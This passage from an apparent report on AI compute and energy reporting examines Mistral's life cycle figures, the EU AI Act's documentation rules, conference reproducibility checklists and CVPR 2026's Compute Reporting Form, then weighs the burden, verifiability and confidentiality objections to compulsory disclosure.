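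Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's, and about 12 times Google's location-based figure. Both companies counted hardware manufacturing, which Carbone 4 describes as a significant share of Mistral's footprint, so including it doesn't explain the remaining gap. The models, answer lengths, machine efficiency and estimates of manufacturing emissions may all differ. Because Mistral doesn't report watt-hours, a reader can't separate these causes or tell from the two figures which assistant is more efficient. Mistral calls its results a first approximation and notes that nobody has published a reliable inventory of the emissions from making GPUs.

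The assessment also gives a total of 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and 281,000 cubic metres of water for Mistral Large 2. Mistral AI introduces this as the footprint of training, but adds that it applies "after 18 months of usage". The Decoder, in *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment*, interprets the total as covering both training and operation. The total is dated January 2025, but Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, so the model could not have had 18 months of use by then. Until Mistral clarifies this, the emissions figure can't be reliably compared with other companies' training emissions.

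Wan and colleagues object to per-prompt figures because these figures omit training and most companies don't publish how many prompts they handle. The objection applies less to Mistral, which recommends that developers also publish the absolute impact of training.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, obliges companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them. Annex XI of the Act lists the contents, which include:

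- the architecture and number of parameters
- the computing resources used for training, for example in FLOPs, and the training time
- the known or estimated energy consumption of the model

A company that doesn't know a model's energy consumption may estimate it from the compute. The list also covers the methods used to detect bias in the training data, where applicable, and the results of the model's evaluation, but it doesn't call for results by group.

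The company must give this documentation to the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, or to national authorities on request. Businesses that build the model into their own products are entitled to a shorter set, which includes the number of parameters but not compute or energy. The public is entitled to neither set, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential. However, the Act requires companies to publish a summary of their training data.

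Developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare either set unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the company then has to notify the Commission. By the rule of thumb for training, a model with 50 billion active parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens. Most companies don't publish their training compute, though it helps determine which rules apply to them.

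A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply with the Act. Its documentation form has entries for total parameters, training compute, training energy in megawatt-hours, and the compute needed for a benchmark task after training. The code encourages companies to consider publishing this information but doesn't require them to. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still comply with the Act. In the 2025 index, signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies.

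The documentation duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, European regulators can demand the parameter count and training energy of any newly released commercial model. Researchers who want to cite those figures still depend on what the company chooses to publish.

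## Does requiring authors to report change anything, and what does it cost?

Conferences decide which papers to publish, so they can make disclosure a condition of submission. Several have done so since 2019, mostly through checklists. There is some evidence on how honestly and carefully authors fill in the checklists, less on whether their papers contain more information as a result, and almost none on whether they run their experiments differently.

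### What the earlier checklists achieved

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes the programme that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. It consisted of a code submission policy, a community challenge to reproduce published results, and a reproducibility checklist that authors filled in when they submitted a paper.

The figures on code are the most useful, because a reviewer can check whether a paper provides it. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) quotes them from the NeurIPS programme's report. In 38.8% of submissions, authors stated that their code was available, but the share fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked, so nearly three in ten of the claims didn't hold up. Of the final versions of accepted papers, 74.4% linked to code.

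The 74.4% doesn't measure the policy's effect. Accepted papers differ from submissions overall, and some authors release their code only after acceptance. NeurIPS also introduced all three measures in the same year, so nobody can separate the checklist's effect from the code policy's.

Magnusson and colleagues studied the checklist that the main natural language processing conferences introduced in 2020. They started with the answers for 13,655 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021, and analysed the 10,405 that were left after excluding papers withdrawn or rejected without review. Three of the four conferences required authors to answer every item, but authors didn't have to put the information in the paper. Of all the answers, 62.7% were "yes".

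The team found signs that papers reported more about efficiency, validation scores, summary statistics and hyperparameters after the checklist was introduced, and that the improvement may then have stalled. They call this a "possible increase" because the earlier data were recorded by people who read the papers, while the later data are the authors' own claims.

Overclaiming alone could produce such an increase. Suppose readers found running times in 30% of papers before the checklist, and 42% of authors ticked that item afterwards. If authors overclaimed as much as they did about code at NeurIPS, the true share would be 42% × 27.7 ÷ 38.8, or 30%, the same as before. Code may be a special case, since an author who intends to publish it later might tick "yes" in good faith. To measure the change reliably, people would need to read papers from both periods with the same instructions.

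Magnusson and colleagues also found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. When they grouped papers by the number of "yes" answers, that number explained 53% of the variation in the groups' acceptance rates with all four conferences pooled, and 22% to 46% within single conferences. These percentages describe group averages, so the checklist is a much weaker predictor of whether an individual paper is accepted. Submissions with a "yes" on an item had an acceptance rate 0.9 percentage points above the average, and those with a "no" were 0.7 points below it.

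This result is a correlation. Careful authors probably run better experiments and describe them better, so more of their papers would be accepted even without a checklist. Papers that answered "yes" to everything were accepted less often than the trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box without checking, and conclude that reviewers judged the paper and ignored the checklist.

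The item on new datasets shows that a simple comparison can mislead. Submissions that included new data and described how it was collected were accepted less often than average, but the description is very unlikely to have hurt them. Submissions with new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 points lower than the rest, whether or not they described the data. The team attributes this gap partly to a habit of valuing models above data.

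Answering "no" on the checklist had limited consequences. About one in eleven of the papers with new data neither shared the data nor described how it was collected, and the conferences still accepted 28.9% of these, compared with 39.4% of all submissions. Reviewers scored papers with a link to code 0.3 points higher for reproducibility, on a five-point scale, but accepted them at nearly the same rate as papers without one. Most reviewers called the checklist useful, but it had little visible effect on which papers they accepted.

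Later data don't settle whether the checklist worked. Chen and colleagues found that the share of language papers that name a GPU nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025, but their data start in the year the checklist was introduced, so there is no earlier period to compare with.

### The CVPR 2026 form

For its 2026 meeting, CVPR required every submission to include a Compute Reporting Form, which is more specific than a checklist. Authors uploaded the form with their supplementary material. According to CVPR (2026), the conference received 16,092 submissions, 24% more than in 2025. The table follows CVPR's guidelines for authors.

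| Section | What it asks for | Status | Time to complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | The machines used | Required | About 5 minutes, with section 5 |
| 2. Task and compute | Compute and performance of the final model and the strongest baseline | Optional | 10 to 15 minutes |
| 3. Additional details | Total development compute, including failed attempts | Optional | No estimate |
| 4. Logs | Anonymized records from Weights & Biases, a service that tracks experiments | Optional | No estimate |
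| 5. Verification | Confirmation, with a box for comments | Required | About 5 minutes, with section 1 |

The required part covers less than the NeurIPS checklist because it doesn't include how long the machines ran. Authors who used several kinds of machine could report the one they used most and mention the others in the comments.

In practice, authors had to submit a form but could leave most of it empty. About three weeks before the deadline, CVPR published a clarification telling those who couldn't or preferred not to report their compute to submit the form with an explanation, such as lack of time, proprietary constraints, competition or institutional policies. The guidelines allow this for the optional sections, but the clarification applies it to "computational data" in general, so it is unclear whether a company could also withhold details of its hardware.

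CVPR promised that the data would not affect acceptance. Reviewers and area chairs, who recommend which papers to accept, did not see the forms. According to the guidelines, a separate Compute Reporting Committee saw them, but the clarification names the program chairs, who run the review process. This difference would matter to an author worried about confidentiality.

CVPR's *Main Conference Program* (2026) lists Roy Schwartz of the Green AI paper and Emma Strubell among the committee's five chairs, and Sasha Luccioni as adviser. People who had spent seven years asking for voluntary disclosure could now test a compulsory form at one of the largest conferences in the field.

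#### Reasons and rewards

The organizers wanted the form to show researchers how much compute different approaches actually use, provide figures for comparison, and help recognize papers that got strong results with little compute. They also wanted to study inequality. According to the clarification, the program chairs might compare the hardware figures with reviewers' scores and decisions. If papers with more compute did much better, the evidence could support government programmes that give researchers access to computers, or work on methods that need less compute, which would also save energy. The guidelines mention the American programme NAIRR and similar schemes in the EU as possible users of the data.

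Authors had an incentive to fill in the optional sections. Those who completed sections 1 to 3 could win an "Efficient CVPR" badge or a "Compute Gold Star", and those who also submitted logs could become a "Compute Transparency Champion". The committee compared papers within similar tasks, using measures such as compute used per unit of performance improvement.

That measure depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose one method raises accuracy from 80% to 82% with 100 GPU-hours, and another raises it from 80% to 81% with 20. The first uses 50 GPU-hours per point and the second 20, so the second is more efficient. If the first team had used an older baseline that scored 76%, its figure would drop to about 17 GPU-hours per point and its method would rank as more efficient. CVPR asked for the strongest baseline, but authors decided which one that was.

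The awards might encourage efficient research in the long run, but the form could hardly have changed the experiments in the papers submitted with it, because many authors must have finished most of their work by the time of the clarification. CVPR has no forms from earlier years, so even a second round would only show whether authors' habits changed after the first.

The organizers will also find it hard to follow up on the papers, because they promised to delete the links between forms and papers in early December 2026, six months after the conference. This protects authors, but after that no one can check whether papers that used more compute were cited more, unless the committee has already saved that information in anonymous form.

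#### What the survey found

CVPR's program chairs promised in the conference programme to present highlights at the June meeting and publish a full report afterwards. Accounts of the June presentation contain only a few results.

*ResNet and YOLO Win Time-Tested Awards at CVPR 2026* (2026), a condensed version of an article by the Chinese publication Machine Heart, gives averages of four GPUs per researcher and 40 gigabytes of memory per project. These units look doubtful. Authors submitted one form per paper, so the four GPUs are more likely to be per paper, which would match the median Hao and colleagues found at other conferences. Four GPUs sharing 40 gigabytes would have 10 each, an eighth of the memory of an H100, so the 40 is probably the memory of a single GPU.

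*61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), an attendee's newsletter, reports that acceptance "correlated strongly with a higher GPU count" but gives no figure for the strength of the correlation. An audience can easily mistake a highly significant correlation for a strong one. With 16,092 papers, a correlation coefficient of 0.016 would be statistically significant, although it would explain less than 0.03% of the variation in acceptance.

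#### Why GPUs may not cause acceptance

GPU ownership and paper acceptance could be strongly correlated even if GPUs had no effect on acceptance. Suppose a conference receives 2,000 papers, half from established laboratories and half from newer ones. Established laboratories own more GPUs, but they write better papers for other reasons, such as having experienced supervisors. The conference therefore accepts 35% of their papers and 15% of the others.

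| | Papers with eight or more GPUs | Accepted | Papers with fewer GPUs | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratories | 800 | 280 (35%) | 200 | 70 (35%) |
| Newer laboratories | 200 | 30 (15%) | 800 | 120 (15%) |
| All | 1,000 | 310 (31%) | 1,000 | 190 (19%) |

Papers with many GPUs have an acceptance rate 12 percentage points higher, but within each kind of laboratory the number of GPUs makes no difference. Research topics could also produce the overall gap. If reviewers favoured video generation, which needs many GPUs, papers with many GPUs would be accepted more often across the conference. Missing data could also distort the figures, since authors who declined to report their hardware are unlikely to be typical.

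Compute may still help because, the newsletter's author suggests, running more experiments raises the chance of finding something that works. The author adds that almost all the award-winning papers came from companies or collaborations with them. Reviewers also tend to ask for extra experiments, which a team with spare GPUs can run more easily. Hiding the form from reviewers doesn't rule out this advantage, because they can see from the paper how extensive the experiments were.

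*CVPR 开幕式* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), describes an exception. ChordEdit, an image-editing method, received the honourable mention for best student paper. Its first and corresponding authors were undergraduates at Guangdong University of Technology, who ran their experiments on old Titan graphics cards. A team can therefore win recognition with little hardware, but one paper among more than 4,000 accepted doesn't show what is typical.

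Comparing papers on the same topic from the same laboratory would remove much of the distortion. Better still, a public computing programme with more qualified applicants than machines could choose among them at random and later compare how many papers the chosen and rejected applicants had accepted. The cause matters for the policy that CVPR had in mind, because if experience explains most of the correlation, giving GPUs to poorer laboratories will raise their acceptance rates much less than the survey suggests.

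#### The 2027 meeting

The pilot may have ended after one year. CVPR's author guidelines for 2027 don't mention the form in their summary of what is new, although that summary includes a rule carried over from 2026, the limit of 25 papers per author. The summary of reasons for rejecting a paper without review doesn't include a missing form either. These omissions suggest, but don't prove, that the form is no longer compulsory.

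The 2027 guidelines do introduce a different compulsory disclosure. Every paper must briefly state how its authors used language models and similar tools, or that they used none, and CVPR will reject papers that don't. Unlike the compute form, this statement is part of the paper, so reviewers see it. CVPR will evidently enforce disclosure when it considers the subject important enough.

### The burden on authors

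The most common objection to compulsory reporting is that researchers already have too many forms to fill in. CVPR's estimate of five minutes comes to about 1,340 hours across all 16,092 submissions, or less than two minutes for each of the 44,011 authors reported by 雷峰网. If everyone had also completed section 2, the form would have taken between 4,000 and 5,400 hours. Each paper had at least three reviews, so if a review takes three hours, reviewing took about 145,000 hours. The form would have added between 1% and 4% to that, depending on how many completed section 2.

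These estimates assume that authors know the answers. Someone who trained one model on one machine does, but a team that spent a year on a project without keeping records may have to search through old cluster logs to estimate its development compute. Development compute is the most useful part of the form to readers, because they can't work it out from the paper.

CVPR accepted estimates based on cloud bills, cluster logs or training time multiplied by the number of GPUs. Chiu's position paper at ICML 2026, which proposed five standard metrics, also recommends accepting rough figures. An estimate wrong by a factor of two still distinguishes a project that used 100 kilowatt-hours from one that used 10,000. It can't show which of two similar methods is more efficient, so authors who make such a comparison should have to measure rather than estimate.

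Advance notice would reduce the burden more than a shorter form. Running a tracker from the first day of a project takes almost no effort, but a tracker can't recover the energy use of an experiment that ended months ago. Chiu's plan to start with optional fields and expect full reports only later would give authors time to start keeping records, whereas CVPR authors had to assemble theirs at the end.

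### Box-ticking

Critics also expect authors to treat a compulsory form as a formality. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) provides the best evidence that many do. It covers the published checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, with 23 questions each and 73,922 answers in all.

Jinnath and Zhao judged 44.9% of the justifications for "no" answers in the main track to be poor or in bad faith, because they were very brief or empty. In 6% of the checklists, the answers contradicted each other. The form groups its questions under five general ones, and some authors answered a general question in a way that conflicted with their answers to the detailed questions beneath it. Fifty-three percent of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impact of their work.

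Some of these judgements are strict. A short justification can be adequate, since "we ran no new experiments" answers a question about compute. Jinnath and Zhao also hold that no author should dismiss the risks of a paper, which is a high standard for work such as a study of how well a program identifies verbs. The contradictions are harder to excuse than short justifications or dismissed risks.

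EMNLP's organizers hoped that authors would answer more carefully if everyone could read their answers. The 2025 data show that publishing answers doesn't prevent careless ones. The data can't show whether publication helped, because the justifications from earlier years are not public.

The study also offers some encouragement to supporters of compute reporting, because Jinnath and Zhao found that authors neglected the questions on ethics and social impact more than those on transparency. An author can dismiss a question about risks in a sentence but has to enter a number in a field for GPU-hours. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for justifications, but this would probably produce longer empty answers. Asking for numbers, and having the submission system reject contradictory answers, would take less effort and be more effective.

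### Figures that nobody can check

Reported numbers can also be wrong. The NeurIPS figures on code show that claims often fail verification even when authors know reviewers can check them. Reviewers can't check GPU-hours at all. In Hao's survey, nearly half of the authors had used more GPUs than their papers stated.

Simple arithmetic catches some reporting errors. Eight GPUs rated at 700 watts can't use more than about 400 kilowatt-hours in 72 hours, so a paper that reports 4,000 for the GPUs in that run has an error. Chiu's paired figures allow a similar check, but a team that leaves out all its failed runs can still report figures that agree.

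CVPR's logs come closer to verification, since they record how busy the GPUs were during each run. But authors didn't have to submit them, even to win an efficiency award. Efficiency awards need verification more than transparency awards do, because an award for low compute gives authors a reason to understate it. A conference could request logs only from finalists for an efficiency award, which would involve a few dozen teams instead of thousands.

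The lack of verification matters less for figures that authors have little reason to distort, such as their GPU model, and random errors in thousands of answers partly cancel out in an average. It matters most for comparisons between two methods, where a small understatement could change which one looks better.

### Trade secrets

Companies sometimes treat their compute use as confidential, since it can reveal what a product costs to develop. CVPR dealt with this by letting authors decline, keeping the forms from reviewers, and promising to publish only anonymous, aggregated results.

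Those protections limit what the form can achieve. Its data can inform a study of the field, but readers of a particular CVPR paper can't use the form to find out how much compute the work took. The social pressure that Henderson and colleagues hoped for also depends on people seeing who used how much.

Refusals can also distort the aggregated results. Suppose 90 papers used 4 GPUs each and 10 papers from companies used 400 each. The mean is 43.6 GPUs. If half of the company papers do not report their use, the mean of the rest falls to 24.8. The median is 4 in both cases. A conference should therefore publish medians as well as means, the number of refusals, and the reasons authors gave for refusing. CVPR asked for those reasons to learn what keeps authors from reporting.

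Morrison and colleagues ask developers to publish the ratio of total compute to the compute of the final run. A company could do this without revealing its budget, because competitors could learn little from the ratio about the cost of either. Readers could still see that the final run used, for example, only a fifth of the total.

### Stigma for dirty grids and large budgets

A researcher in a country that burns coal could look irresponsible next to a colleague with hydroelectric power, even after using less electricity. For example, if the first uses 100 kilowatt-hours at 820 grams of CO2e each, the emissions are 82 kg. If the second uses 500 kilowatt-hours at 24 grams each, they are 12 kg.

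Chiu's reply is to publish energy, actual emissions and the emissions calculated for a common reference grid. At the world average of 445 grams, the two experiments would come to 45 kg and 223 kg, so the researcher on the coal grid would no longer look worse. Readers who want to know the effect on the climate could still see the actual emissions. This answers the objection well, provided that readers look at all three figures. A conference that wants to prevent unfair comparisons could print the energy first.

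Large compute budgets are different, because they do reflect a choice by the authors. CVPR assured authors that it would not penalize heavy compute use and that such papers could still win recognition. Schwartz and colleagues wanted reviewers to credit efficiency. Some critics of the compute race might similarly want reviewers to consider whether the gain justified the compute, but a confidential form prevents this.

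Nobody knows how reviewers would react to seeing compute figures. They might mark down a compute-heavy paper as wasteful or be impressed by the scale of its experiments. A conference could find out by showing the figures to the reviewers of a random half of the submissions and comparing the scores. CVPR's pilot couldn't test this because no reviewer saw a form.

### Advantages for well-equipped laboratories

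Small laboratories have the opposite fear, that reviewers who learn how few GPUs they used will dismiss their experiments as too limited. If the correlation at CVPR reflects a real preference for large experiments, showing reviewers compute figures could strengthen it. Withholding the figures from reviewers avoids this problem, and small teams can compete for efficiency awards.

Well-equipped laboratories may still find the awards easier to win, because they are more likely to use tracking software already and to have an engineer who can export the logs. The transparency award required Weights & Biases logs, which put teams that kept their records another way at a disadvantage. Accepting any standard log format would help those teams.

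Efficiency figures also depend on whether they include earlier work by others. A method such as ChordEdit needs no training, because it edits images with a model that someone else has already trained. An accurate figure for the team's own compute would be tiny, and it is the relevant figure for another group that wants to use the method. But it leaves out the training of the underlying model, so it can't be compared directly with the compute of a team that trained its model from scratch. A form could include one extra field for the pretrained models a team started from, so that readers could add the compute used to train them where the developer has published it.
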